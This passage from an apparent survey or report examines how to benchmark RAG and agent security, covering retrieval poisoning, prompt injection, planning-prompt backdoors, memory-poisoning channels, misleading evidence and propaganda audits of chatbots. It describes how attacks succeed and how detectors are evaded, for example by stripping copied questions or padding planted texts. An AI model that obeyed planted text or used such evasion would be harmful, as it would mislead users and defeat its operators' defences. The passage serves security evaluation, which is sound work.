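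Five of the datasets are standard collections of questions with large databases: Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ. The other ten are denser versions of these. For each type of attack, Zhang, Xin and colleagues chose 100 questions per collection that the system did not answer in the attacker's favour without an attack. By default, the retriever returned five texts and GPT-4o-mini answered the question. The same model judged whether each answer was correct or matched the one the attacker wanted.

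*SafeRAG* (2025), the first Chinese-language security benchmark for RAG, is narrower. Its four attack tasks all involve injected text, and it leaves out backdoored models and databases of images or structured data. Zhang, Xin and colleagues built their benchmark partly because SafeRAG doesn't thoroughly evaluate the existing poisoning attacks. Their benchmark leaves out attacks that modify the retriever, which they consider unrealistic for most attackers.

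### How many planted texts reach the model

RAG Security Bench measures retrieval with an F1 score. If the attacker plants $M$ texts for a question and $r$ of them are among the $K$ returned, precision is $r/K$, recall is $r/M$, and

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{K+M}.$$

The $F_1$ score can reach 1 only if $M=K$. Both versions of CorruptRAG scored 1.00 on HotpotQA with $K=5$, so the benchmark must have planted five texts per question for them, although *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) lists CorruptRAG as an attack that needs only one. With five texts planted and five retrieved, $F_1$ is the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

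On Natural Questions (NQ), black-box PoisonedRAG had an $F_1$ of 0.96, so on average 4.8 of the five retrieved texts came from the attacker. Its attack success rate (ASR) was only 62%, so in most of its failures the model received the attacker's texts but did not give the attacker's answer. The white-box version, which can read the retriever's weights, did only slightly better, at 64%.

Earlier work reported success rates above 90% for PoisonedRAG. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute their lower rates to the choice of models, because the original answering model is no longer available and the LLM that writes the planted texts also affects the result. When they used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the texts, the ASR rose from 62% to 84%. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the default to save money, estimating that this attack on NQ costs about $10 with it and $96 with GPT-4.1. But $96 for 100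 questions is about a dollar per question, which an attacker with one target could easily afford. The headline results therefore understate what an attacker can achieve on a modest budget.

### The effect of database density

In the original NQ database, the retriever usually finds only one text that supports the correct answer. To see how much this matters, Zhang, Xin and colleagues added 5 correct texts per target question to make a medium version of each database, and 30 to make a large one. These are the results on NQ:

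| Attack | ASR: original, medium, large | Planted share of retrieved texts: original, medium, large |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62%, 11%, 3% | 96%, 48%, 19% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94%, 16%, 8% | 91%, 20%, 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89%, 14%, 0% | 86%, 7%, 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88%, 50%, 20% | 95%, 40%, 17% |
| JamInject | 85%, 3%, 2% | 75%, 6%, 2% |

Adding 500 texts to a database of 2.68 million enlarges it by only about 0.02%, and adding 3,000 enlarges it by about 0.1%, but the additions raised the number of correct texts close to the target questions. In the original database, five planted texts can push the single correct one out of the search results, so the model reads almost nothing but the attacker's material. Under the benchmark's standard instructions, the model is also supposed to answer from the texts it receives. A test on the original database exaggerates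 the threat to questions that many documents answer, but it is more realistic for a question that only one document answers, such as a detail of a company's travel policy.

The denser databases probably err in the other direction. Zhang, Xin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the extra texts to support the correct answer, then put the target question at the start of each one to make it easier to retrieve. Black-box attacks do the same, but genuine documents rarely begin with the exact question a user will ask.

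CorruptRAG-AK stayed strongest as the density rose. On the medium database, its texts made up a slightly smaller share of the retrieved texts than PoisonedRAG's but changed over four times as many answers, so they must be more persuasive. The preprint's introduction names CorruptRAG-AS as the attack that stays strong, but it is CorruptRAG-AK in both the main results and the discussion of them. CorruptRAG-AS failed because the retriever rarely returned its texts.

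A low ASR can also hide much of the damage. PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's chosen answer on only 11% of questions with the medium database, but accuracy fell to 65%, from 98% without an attack. About a quarter of the answers were neither correct nor the one the attacker chose. These would still count as successes for an attacker who only wanted to make the system unreliable.

### What the defences achieved

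Four of the seven defences change the prompt or the way the system handles retrieved texts. Paraphrasing rewords the question before the search. InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the texts support its answer and to rely on its own knowledge if they don't help. RobustRAG answers the question from each text separately, then combines the answers using their keywords. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and merge this with the retrieved texts.

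Two defences try to detect planted texts, one by their high perplexity and the other by their unusually long vectors. The last, TrustRAG, combines a similarity filter with the model's own knowledge.

Each cell gives the ASR followed by the accuracy. Without an attack or a defence, accuracy was 82% on the original NQ database and 98% on the large one.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, original | CorruptRAG-AK, original | PoisonedRAG, large | CorruptRAG-AK, large |
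|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 27% | 88%, 4% | 3%, 89% | 20%, 74% |
| Paraphrasing | 62%, 25% | 83%, 4% | 4%, 86% | 17%, 73% |
| InstructRAG | 57%, 39% | 62%, 37% | 4%, 94% | 13%, 82% |
| RobustRAG | 31%, 43% | 26%, 46% | 4%, 82% | 7%, 79% |
| AstuteRAG | 58%, 39% | 69%, 23% | 3%, 97% | 16%, 83% |
| Perplexity | 60%, 27% | 89%, 4% | 3%, 87% | 23%, 72% |
| Vector length | 61%, 27% | 89%, 4% | 3%, 87% | 23%, 73% |
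| TrustRAG | 5%, 68% | 4%, 70% | 3%, 73% | 6%, 71% |

TrustRAG is clearly the best defence on the original database. On the large database, it has the lowest accuracy of all, and against PoisonedRAG it lowers accuracy by 16 points without reducing the ASR. AstuteRAG does best against PoisonedRAG on the large database, although it hardly reduced the attack's success on the original one. Testing at only one level of density could therefore lead people to choose the wrong defence.

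TrustRAG loses accuracy because it deletes harmless texts. During the PoisonedRAG attack, it removed 3% of the harmless texts retrieved from the original database, 94% from the medium one and 99% from the large one. Its first stage treats similarity between texts as a sign of poisoning, and the added correct texts are unusually similar because one model wrote them all and those for a given question open with the same words. Genuine documents on one subject might differ enough to be kept, so these figures may overstate the problem.

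With nearly every text gone, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The 73% accuracy on the large database therefore roughly measures how well GPT-4o-mini can answer Google users' questions without the database. Accuracy would probably be far lower for questions about a company's private files.

The prompting defences work much better against denial of service. On the original NQ database, JamOracle made the undefended system refuse 87% of its target questions. InstructRAG reduced this to 0% and AstuteRAG to 1%, with accuracy of 78% and 73% respectively. These results need a baseline, however, because a defence can itself cause refusals. In the medium NQ database, the retriever returned none of Phantom's planted texts, and the undefended system refused no questions. With RobustRAG, it refused 10%, and the benchmark counted these refusals as successful attacks. In the same test,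 TrustRAG removed every retrieved text although none were poisoned, and accuracy fell from 100% to 72%.

The two detectors had almost no effect on targeted poisoning. They rarely flagged harmless texts, but they missed nearly all of the planted ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues argue that texts in a large database vary too much for one threshold to work.

Some figures in their detection tables are misleading or inconsistent. On the large NQ database, the perplexity filter must have let through essentially all the texts retrieved under PoisonedRAG, because 81% of them were harmless and it classified 81% correctly. Yet its reported miss rate was 57%, down from 100% on the original database, probably because questions for which the retriever returned no planted text were counted as having no misses. For CorruptRAG-AK on the original database, the same filter is listed with no misses and no false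 alarms but only 14% of decisions correct, which can't all be true.

### What the planted texts give away

Kumar and Sahaym found a more general weakness in these tests. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every planted text, so a filter can score well just by checking for the question. Of the 21 published evaluations of defences they surveyed, at least eight used planted texts with this feature, and another five used texts that stood out by their length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how often the defence removed harmless texts at the threshold it would use in practice.

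They then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's NQ texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the edited texts for their target questions, so the attack remained viable. But RAGuard, a filter that compares the perplexity of different parts of a text and checks the text's similarity to the question, missed 76% of them, up from 19% before the edit. (A dataset of misleading texts that nobody planted is also called RAGuard.) A crude detector that only checked whether a text contained the question had missed none of the original texts, but it missed 88% of the edited ones.

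TrustRAG's published filter removed 99.6% of the planted texts with the question and 98.0% without it, but it was vulnerable to padded texts. In a medical database, the planted texts were much shorter than the genuine ones, and a detector that measured only length caught all of them with no false alarms. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted texts with shuffled, meaningless words, the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage rose from 0% to 83%.

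These experiments used 40 test questions per database and a single retriever, and Kumar and Sahaym generated all the poisoned texts themselves except the NQ texts. The exact rates may not carry over to other systems, but the deletion test is strong evidence about RAGuard because only one feature changed. The deletion test is also relevant to RAG Security Bench. In the original databases, an exact copy of the target question is a nearly perfect sign of a black-box attack, but in the denser ones the added correct texts also contain the question. A filter that relied on this sign would therefore delete the documents that protect the system.

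### What a retrieval test has to fix

A test should measure each defence at several densities, using genuine documents where possible, and report how many correct texts the retriever finds for each question before the attack. It should also vary the subject matter. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats a database's subject matter as a separate security variable and notes that RAGuard was less effective on technical texts.

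The number of planted texts matters mainly in relation to the number retrieved. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) evaluates a defence with one planted text among ten retrieved, while RAG Security Bench allows five among five. Even with identical models, the two ASRs would not be comparable. If a test records $r$, the number of planted texts that reach the model for each question, it can separate the two conditions:

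$$\text{ASR}=\sum_{r}\Pr(r)\,\Pr(\text{attacker's answer}\mid r).$$

A filter should shift $\Pr(r)$ towards zero, whereas a better prompt should lower the second factor. The test also needs cases in which no single planted text is enough to mislead the model. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) uses passages that mislead only in combination with legitimate evidence. A test with five planted texts that each mislead on their own would not cover such cases.

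Whether an attack works can depend on the retriever. RAG Security Bench normally compares vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. When it used the dot product, which takes length into account, Phantom's ASR on the original NQ database rose from 0% to 97%. CorruptRAG-AS had an ASR of 15% on the medium database with the default retriever and 66% with a closely related one, so the preprint's claim about the attack's strength would have been reasonable under different settings. Many systems also have a reranker, which reorders the retrieved texts and keeps the most relevant. According to *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, this step can greatly weaken earlier attacks, so a test without a reranker may overstate the risk to systems that have one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works and lists standardised evaluation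 and more realistic targets as directions for future work.

Finally, a test has to state what the attacker knows. RAG Security Bench specifies what the attacker knows about the database, the retriever, the LLM and the question, but not about the defence. This omission matters because *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence that fails against an attacker who has only read its specification. Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own detector, allowing the attacker up to 500 attempts per document to learn whether the detector would admit it, and 97.7% of the poisoned documents eventually got through.

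## How should resistance to false information be measured?

Most of the filters tested on poisoned databases look for signs of tampering, such as a copied question or a group of texts that resemble each other too closely. A false document may have none of these signs. It could be a single well-written page that gives the wrong opening date for a bridge and contains no instruction, trigger or odd wording. To catch it, a defence has to judge whether the claim is true. A benchmark has to test that judgement without letting a system pass by ignoring everything it reads.

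### Misleading posts that nobody planted

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called RAGuard, which is unrelated to the filter of the same name. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, about half of which the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated true. For each claim, the researchers searched Reddit and kept the top ten posts, which gave them 16,331 documents. People wrote these posts to persuade other people, not to attack an AI system.

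GPT-4 then read each claim with one post and judged the claim true or false. The post was labelled "supporting" if GPT-4's answer matched PolitiFact's verdict (16.4% of posts), "misleading" if it didn't (11.1%), and "unrelated" if GPT-4 considered the post irrelevant (72.5%).

Eight models judged the claims with and without posts, after a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. The table shows their accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

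| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Only misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
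| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Every model did worse with retrieved posts than with none. The loss ranged from less than a point for o4-mini, which could be chance, to 12 points for DeepSeek R1 with five posts. These results don't depend on GPT-4's labels, because PolitiFact supplied the correct answers.

The last column does depend on the labels, and it probably exaggerates the harm. A post counted as misleading whenever GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, even if GPT-4 would have been wrong without it. Difficult claims were therefore more likely to have a misleading post. The last column covers only the 788 claims that have one, which are harder than the full set in the first column. A fairer baseline would be each model's accuracy on those 788 claims without posts.

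A post can also mislead a model without containing anything false. In one example, the claim and the post were about different years, and the model missed the difference. As Zeng and colleagues intended, the label therefore describes how a model reads a text rather than whether the text is true. They had two other models label a sample and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with GPT-4's labels. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.650 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The labels therefore reflect more than GPT-4's own quirks, but models of the same generation may share weaknesses that later ones lack.

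The paper reports that misleading posts reduced accuracy by an average of 46.5% relative to accuracy without posts. Its table gives 43.5% for all eight models, and 46.5% only if OLMo-1B is left out. OLMo-1B had the smallest relative loss, 23%, because it was barely better than guessing even without the posts. A benchmark that ranked systems by smallest relative loss would therefore put the least knowledgeable one first.

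Zeng and colleagues also tested Corrective RAG, a defence that scores the relevance of retrieved documents and searches the web when the scores are low. Llama 2's accuracy was 50.6% without documents and 37.2% with this defence. A misleading post is usually relevant, so checking relevance does little to identify it.

### True and false evidence on the same questions

RAGuard mainly measures how much documents can hurt, whereas *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) also measures how much they can help. The study used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, from two test collections that NIST published. Human assessors had already labelled documents as helpful if they agreed with the medical consensus, or harmful if they contradicted it. The researchers added six types of false document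 written by LLMs. The most effective type, which they call "Liar", is written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer instead of being adapted from an existing text.

They gave the models the documents directly, which leaves out the question of whether a retriever would find them. This table shows accuracy on the 27 general health questions, worded neutrally, with at most one document:

| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful, human-written | Liar |
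|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

Models resisted false information better on COVID-19 questions, where GPT-5 scored 31.1% when given a Liar document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that this is because developers put more effort into training models against pandemic misinformation. That explanation is plausible, since GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both sets of questions without documents.

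Adding a helpful document reduced the damage. When the user's wording leaned towards the right answer, GPT-4.1 answered only 1.7% of the general health questions correctly with a Liar document alone. With a helpful document as well, it answered 39.1% or 45.0% correctly, depending on the order of the documents. When eight of ten passages were helpful, accuracy was usually close to 100%.

In another test, a ranking model chose the ten passages from the whole collection. More than nine of them were false texts written by LLMs, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral general health questions fell to 13.0%. However, the researchers had included six such texts for every helpful one, so more than three quarters of the collection was false before any ranking. The result shows what happens when false texts dominate search results, but not how often that would occur.

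The user's wording also affected accuracy. Without any document, GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health questions fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the question presupposed the wrong answer. A benchmark that words every question neutrally will not measure this effect.

The general health set has 229 helpful documents but only 27 questions, and the published error margins appear to be calculated as if each document were an independent test. The true uncertainty is larger because a few unusual questions could shift every figure.

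### Scoring both directions

A benchmark can combine the two kinds of evidence in a two-sided score. The tester first asks each question without documents. If the system answers correctly, the tester asks again with a false document. If it answers wrongly, the tester asks again with a true document that contains the correct answer. The two scores are

$$R=\Pr(\text{right with a false document}\mid\text{right without documents}),$$

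$$C=\Pr(\text{right with a true document}\mid\text{wrong without documents}).$$

$R$ measures resistance to false evidence, and $C$ measures how readily the system accepts correction.

Suppose there are 100 questions, and four systems can each answer 70 of them correctly without documents. When given documents, one system ignores all of them, one accepts all of them, one accepts each with 50% probability, and one usually accepts true documents and rejects false ones.

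| System | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | $R+C-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every document | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0 |
| Believes every document | 0 of 70 (0%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 35 of 70 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 |
| Usually judges correctly | 63 of 70 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0.7 |

A system that ignores every document it retrieves would look perfectly safe on a test that used only false documents, but it would be useless for retrieval because it could not use information from accurate documents either.

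The last column summarises the two scores as $R+C-1$. If a system accepts documents at a rate $p$ whether or not they are true, then $R=1-p$ and $C=p$, so this value is always 0. An average of $R$ and $C$ would give the first three systems 50%, which looks like moderate ability. A benchmark should still publish both scores, since a hospital and a news search engine would weigh the two errors differently.

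Amirshahi and colleagues didn't calculate these scores, but their accuracy figures set limits on them. If $A$ is accuracy and the questions have similar numbers of documents,

$$R\le\frac{A_{\text{false}}}{A_{\text{none}}},\qquad C\ge\frac{A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{none}}}{1-A_{\text{none}}}.$$

With Liar documents, GPT-5's $R$ on the neutral general health questions is at most $2.6/81.6$, or about 3%, and its $C$ is at least $17.1/18.4$, or about 93%, which puts it very close to the system that believes everything. With harmful documents written by people, its $R$ could be as high as 53%.

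The true and false documents must differ only in whether they are true. In the health study, people wrote the helpful documents and LLMs wrote the Liar ones, so a filter that only detected LLM prose could do well on both scores. A fair test would include true documents written by the same LLMs.

$R$ also covers only questions that the system could already answer, where it can compare the false document with information it already has. People often use retrieval for questions that the model can't answer alone. If the only document retrieved for such a question is false, the system has little basis for rejecting it and should usually look for another source or decline to answer. A benchmark should count these cases separately.

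### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked three fact-checking systems. Two of them, DEFAME and InFact, are built from LLM agents and split a claim into smaller questions, then look for evidence on each. The third is a simple checker that searches once for the whole claim.

The claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that professional fact-checkers have judged. Each claim has its own store of about 823 web texts on average. The researchers used only claims that the system under attack had judged correctly, which left between 265 and 274 claims per system. The attacker can't see inside the system but can read the explanation it publishes with each verdict, and writes false evidence to contradict the reasoning in that explanation.

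At a poison rate of 1%, or about eight planted texts per claim, the results were:

| System | Verdict reversed | Any wrong verdict | Planted share of retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checker | 43.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| DEFAME | 42.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| InFact | 46.0% | 65.3% | 25.4% |

"Reversed" means that a true claim became false or a false one true. The next column also includes verdicts of "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". InFact retrieved far fewer planted texts than the others but reversed its verdict about as often, so keeping most planted texts out of the search results is not enough to prevent reversals.

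Publishing explanations seems to help attackers who can plant only a few texts. At the 1% rate, the attack reversed 46.0% of InFact's verdicts when the attacker used the explanations to decide which points to concentrate on, and 33.6% when the attacker spread the texts evenly. At 8%, the difference was only 3 percentage points. But users need the explanations to check a verdict, so hiding them would also have a drawback.

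A similarity filter like TrustRAG's cut DEFAME's reversed verdicts from 33.5% to 10.0% against the older PoisonedRAG attack. But 35.3% of verdicts were still wrong, even though only 13.4% of the retrieved texts were planted. The filter may have removed genuine evidence that DEFAME needed.

Some of these verdicts might also have changed without any attack, because the models ran at a temperature of 1, which makes their answers vary. The published results don't include a repeat run without poison, which would show how many. The crudest attack, which planted the false claim or a denial of the true one, reversed 14.6% to 24.2% of verdicts at the 1% rate and hardly more at 8%. Random variation would produce roughly the same pattern. A benchmark should repeat the clean run several times and subtract the changes that occur without poison.

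The experiment also covers only half of the two-sided score, because it leaves out the claims the systems got wrong at first. Adding correct evidence for those claims would show whether a filter also blocks corrections.

### Falsehoods learned in training

When a false claim is in a document, a tester can remove the document and see what changes. If the model learned the claim in training, the tester instead needs a clean model trained in the same way for comparison, as Alber and colleagues had in their medical experiment. The team simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training collection, with false medical texts written by AI, according to NYU Langone, where members of the team work. One fabricated study claimed that opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia is safe. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the resulting errors.

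A benchmark's total score may not reveal false information planted on a few subjects. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten of them on subjects the attacker targeted. If the poisoned model gets five more of those ten wrong, its total score falls by only 0.5 percentage points, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. The tester therefore needs many questions about each planted claim, as well as questions about related subjects to see whether the error has spread.

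The team's knowledge-graph check caught most harmful content but also raised false alarms. It works with any model and runs in near-real time on consumer hardware. The graph needs updating, so a test should include recent true findings that the graph doesn't yet contain. If the checker treats unfamiliar relationships as false, it will block correct advice about new drugs.

Testers can adapt the two-sided score to falsehoods a model has learned. They give the poisoned model a correct document about the planted claim and count how often the model abandons its false answer, then do the same for ordinary errors it makes on other subjects. If planted errors are harder to correct, retrieval alone won't protect users from them.

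### Audits of planted propaganda

Audits of public chatbots test real products, but the auditors can't control what the models learned or what they retrieve. The best-known audits concern the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that 48.2% of the answers debunked the claim and 18.2% were inconclusive.

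The audit tested 15 false narratives in three ways each, according to UNITED24 Media. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes the three types of prompt in NewsGuard's 2024 audit: a neutral question about the claim, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt written as if by a "malign actor". The last type tests for misuse, because it checks whether a chatbot will help to spread a falsehood. If the 2025 audit used the same types, its headline figure combines misuse with the chatbots' own errors.

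Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, and for choosing obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also say NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim when those answers had flagged it as disinformation.

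All 34 citations came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to successful manipulation of the models. Database density had a similar effect, as planted texts did most damage to questions that few other documents answered. But data voids and manipulation can overlap. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how propagandists can exploit a void by repeating a story across many fringe sites.

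The lower figure comes from 416 answers to only 13 prompts, so choosing a few different prompts could change it considerably. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so the figure also depends heavily on which chatbots the researchers included. Each chatbot also controlled whether it searched the web (*Additional methodological details appendix*, 2025), so the study can't separate claims the models had learned from claims they had just retrieved. A controlled benchmark should test every question with search on and with search off.

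Refusals can also distort an audit. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases, twice the rate of a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. If the earlier rate was 17.5%, the share of answers that repeated false claims rose from about 25% to 35% but did not double. The share of all questions on which the chatbots neither refused nor repeated the claim also rose, from about 51% to 65%.

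The scores for individual chatbots are less certain than they look. They are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot answered 30 prompts. If so, Claude's 10% is three failures and Gemini's 16.67% is five, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer experiment with NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time. The questions and tools differed from those used in 2025, so it is impossible to say how much of the change in results is real improvement. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than traditional search engines did, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

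All these audits used only false claims, so a chatbot that called every surprising story propaganda would get a perfect score. To measure judgement, an audit also needs true stories that sound equally unlikely, cover equally obscure subjects and are tested with the same style of question.

### Disputed and changing facts

So far, each question has had one known answer. RAGuard ensures this by leaving out PolitiFact's intermediate verdicts, such as "half true", and counts any response other than true or false as an error. AVeriTeC also allows the verdicts "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence", which suit many real claims better.

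This choice affects how we interpret attacks. At the 1% poison rate, about 19% of InFact's verdicts changed to one of these two uncertain answers. The attack did some damage, because the system had judged those claims correctly before. But uncertainty is a reasonable response to contradictory texts, and it is usually less harmful than a reversed verdict. A benchmark should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

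A scoring rule can also make abstaining worthwhile when the system is unsure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. A system whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a system should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9, which might suit questions about drug doses, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A system that always abstains scores 0, so it can't pass as a good one.

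Reporting disagreement is right when credible sources disagree, but it can also mislead. Of the 30 answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues that cited Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, about a third presented those sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports", which makes a planted story seem more credible than it is. The benchmark's builders must therefore decide in advance which positions on each disputed question have serious support. They can then test whether a planted document moves the system from a fair account of the disagreement to one side of it.

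A document that reports a recent change, such as a company's new head, contradicts what the model learned, just as a false document would. A defence that settles such conflicts by relying on the model's memory will reject true updates along with false claims. To test for this, a benchmark needs to date each question and include pairs of documents about events after the model's training, one reporting a real change and the other an invented change in the same style. The model can't tell from memory which change is real, so the test must also give it a reliable source to check.

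## What must be tested when the model is an agent with tools and memory?

When a chatbot repeats a false claim, its user can still check the answer before acting on it. An agent may itself act on the claim by sending an email, running a command or paying a bill. An agent with long-term memory may do this much later. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, the same assistant strongly recommends a particular cloud supplier because someone has manipulated it, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

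A planted entry does harm only if the agent stores it, recalls it in a later session, proposes a harmful action and carries that action out. Many tests stop before the agent acts. RAG Security Bench checked only the model's answers, and Hu and colleagues counted a hostile command as soon as the model wrote it.

### Several attacks in one framework

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to test different kinds of attack on agents together. They built 10 agents for 10 scenarios, such as e-commerce, finance and autonomous driving, with 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools. They ran 10 prompt injections, a memory-poisoning attack, a backdoor in the planning prompt and 4 mixed attacks on 13 models, and also tested 11 defences. An attack counted as successful if the agent used the attacker's tools.

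| Attack | What the attacker changes | Average ASR | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's prompt | 72.7% | 25.2% and 98.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Text that a tool returns | 27.6% | 4.8% and 62.5% |
| Memory poisoning | Saved plans that the agent retrieves | 7.9% | 1.9% and 25.7% |
| Planning-prompt backdoor | Worked examples in the system prompt, and a trigger in the user's prompt | 42.1% | 4.8% and 100% |
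| Mixed attack | The user's prompt, tool output and memory | 84.3% | 40.8% and 100% |

None of these attacks changes the model's training or weights, so a defence that inspects or repairs weights would have nothing to remove. The attacker can't see inside the model, but can add tools to the agent's toolkit and text to its system prompt, for instance by posing as a prompt-writing specialist. The "backdoor" consists of worked examples that contain an extra malicious step, much like those in BadChain.

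Direct injection probably accounts for most of the mixed attack's success, since it reached 72.7% alone. Direct injection requires the attacker to alter the user's own request, which someone who can only plant a web page can't do.

Rewriting the user's request was the best defence against direct injection, lowering the average attack success rate (ASR) from 78.4% to 44.5%. Paraphrasing lowered it to 56.9%, though on GPT-4o it raised the ASR from 55.5% to 62.5%. Marking off the user's request with delimiters made almost no difference. Against indirect injection, none of the three defences tested lowered the average ASR of 28.0% by more than about 3 percentage points.

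Zhang, Huang and colleagues also combined safety and utility in one score, called net resilient performance:

$$\text{NRP}=\text{PNA}\times(1-\text{ASR}).$$

PNA is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes with no attack and no defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them and had an average ASR of 56.4%, so its NRP was 43.6%, the highest of the 13 models. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR, 19.0%, and would rank first on that measure alone, but it completed none of the ordinary tasks, so its NRP was 0.

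The combined score does not distinguish an agent that completes every task but falls for half of the attacks from one that completes half of the tasks and resists every attack, since both score 50%. To compare defences, a tester would also have to measure task completion and attack resistance again with each defence running, because a defence can reduce PNA.

### Getting into memory and back out

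The ASR of 7.9% makes memory poisoning look like a minor threat. But the attacker in that test could not see the memory database, and had to hope that the agent would save a record of a manipulated task and later retrieve it for a similar one. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, looked more closely at how agents decide what to save. They describe four channels:

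- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- A standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to save, for example, anything relevant.
- The agent summarises a long history to free up space, which is called compaction.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. The tester first gives the agent a task that involves planted text, then checks whether the attacker's instruction is in the agent's memory. Next, the tester starts a new session with a related request and checks whether the stored entry influences what the agent does. An LLM judges both steps, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

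The two agent programs tested, OpenClaw and HERMES, both ran the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "used" is the share of stored entries that influenced the next session, and "both" is the product of the two rates.

| What the planted text does | OpenClaw: stored | Used | Both | HERMES: stored | Used | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
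| Makes the instruction depend on a likely reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeats a claim so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Presents a falsehood as ordinary information | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Imitates a record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Adds a harmful step to a new skill | No such channel | | | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

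OpenClaw stored the conditional instructions almost four times as often as the plain ones, but seldom acted on them afterwards. When both steps are counted, the two attacks succeeded about equally often. A test that measured only what was stored in memory would have made the conditional attack look far more dangerous than the plain one.

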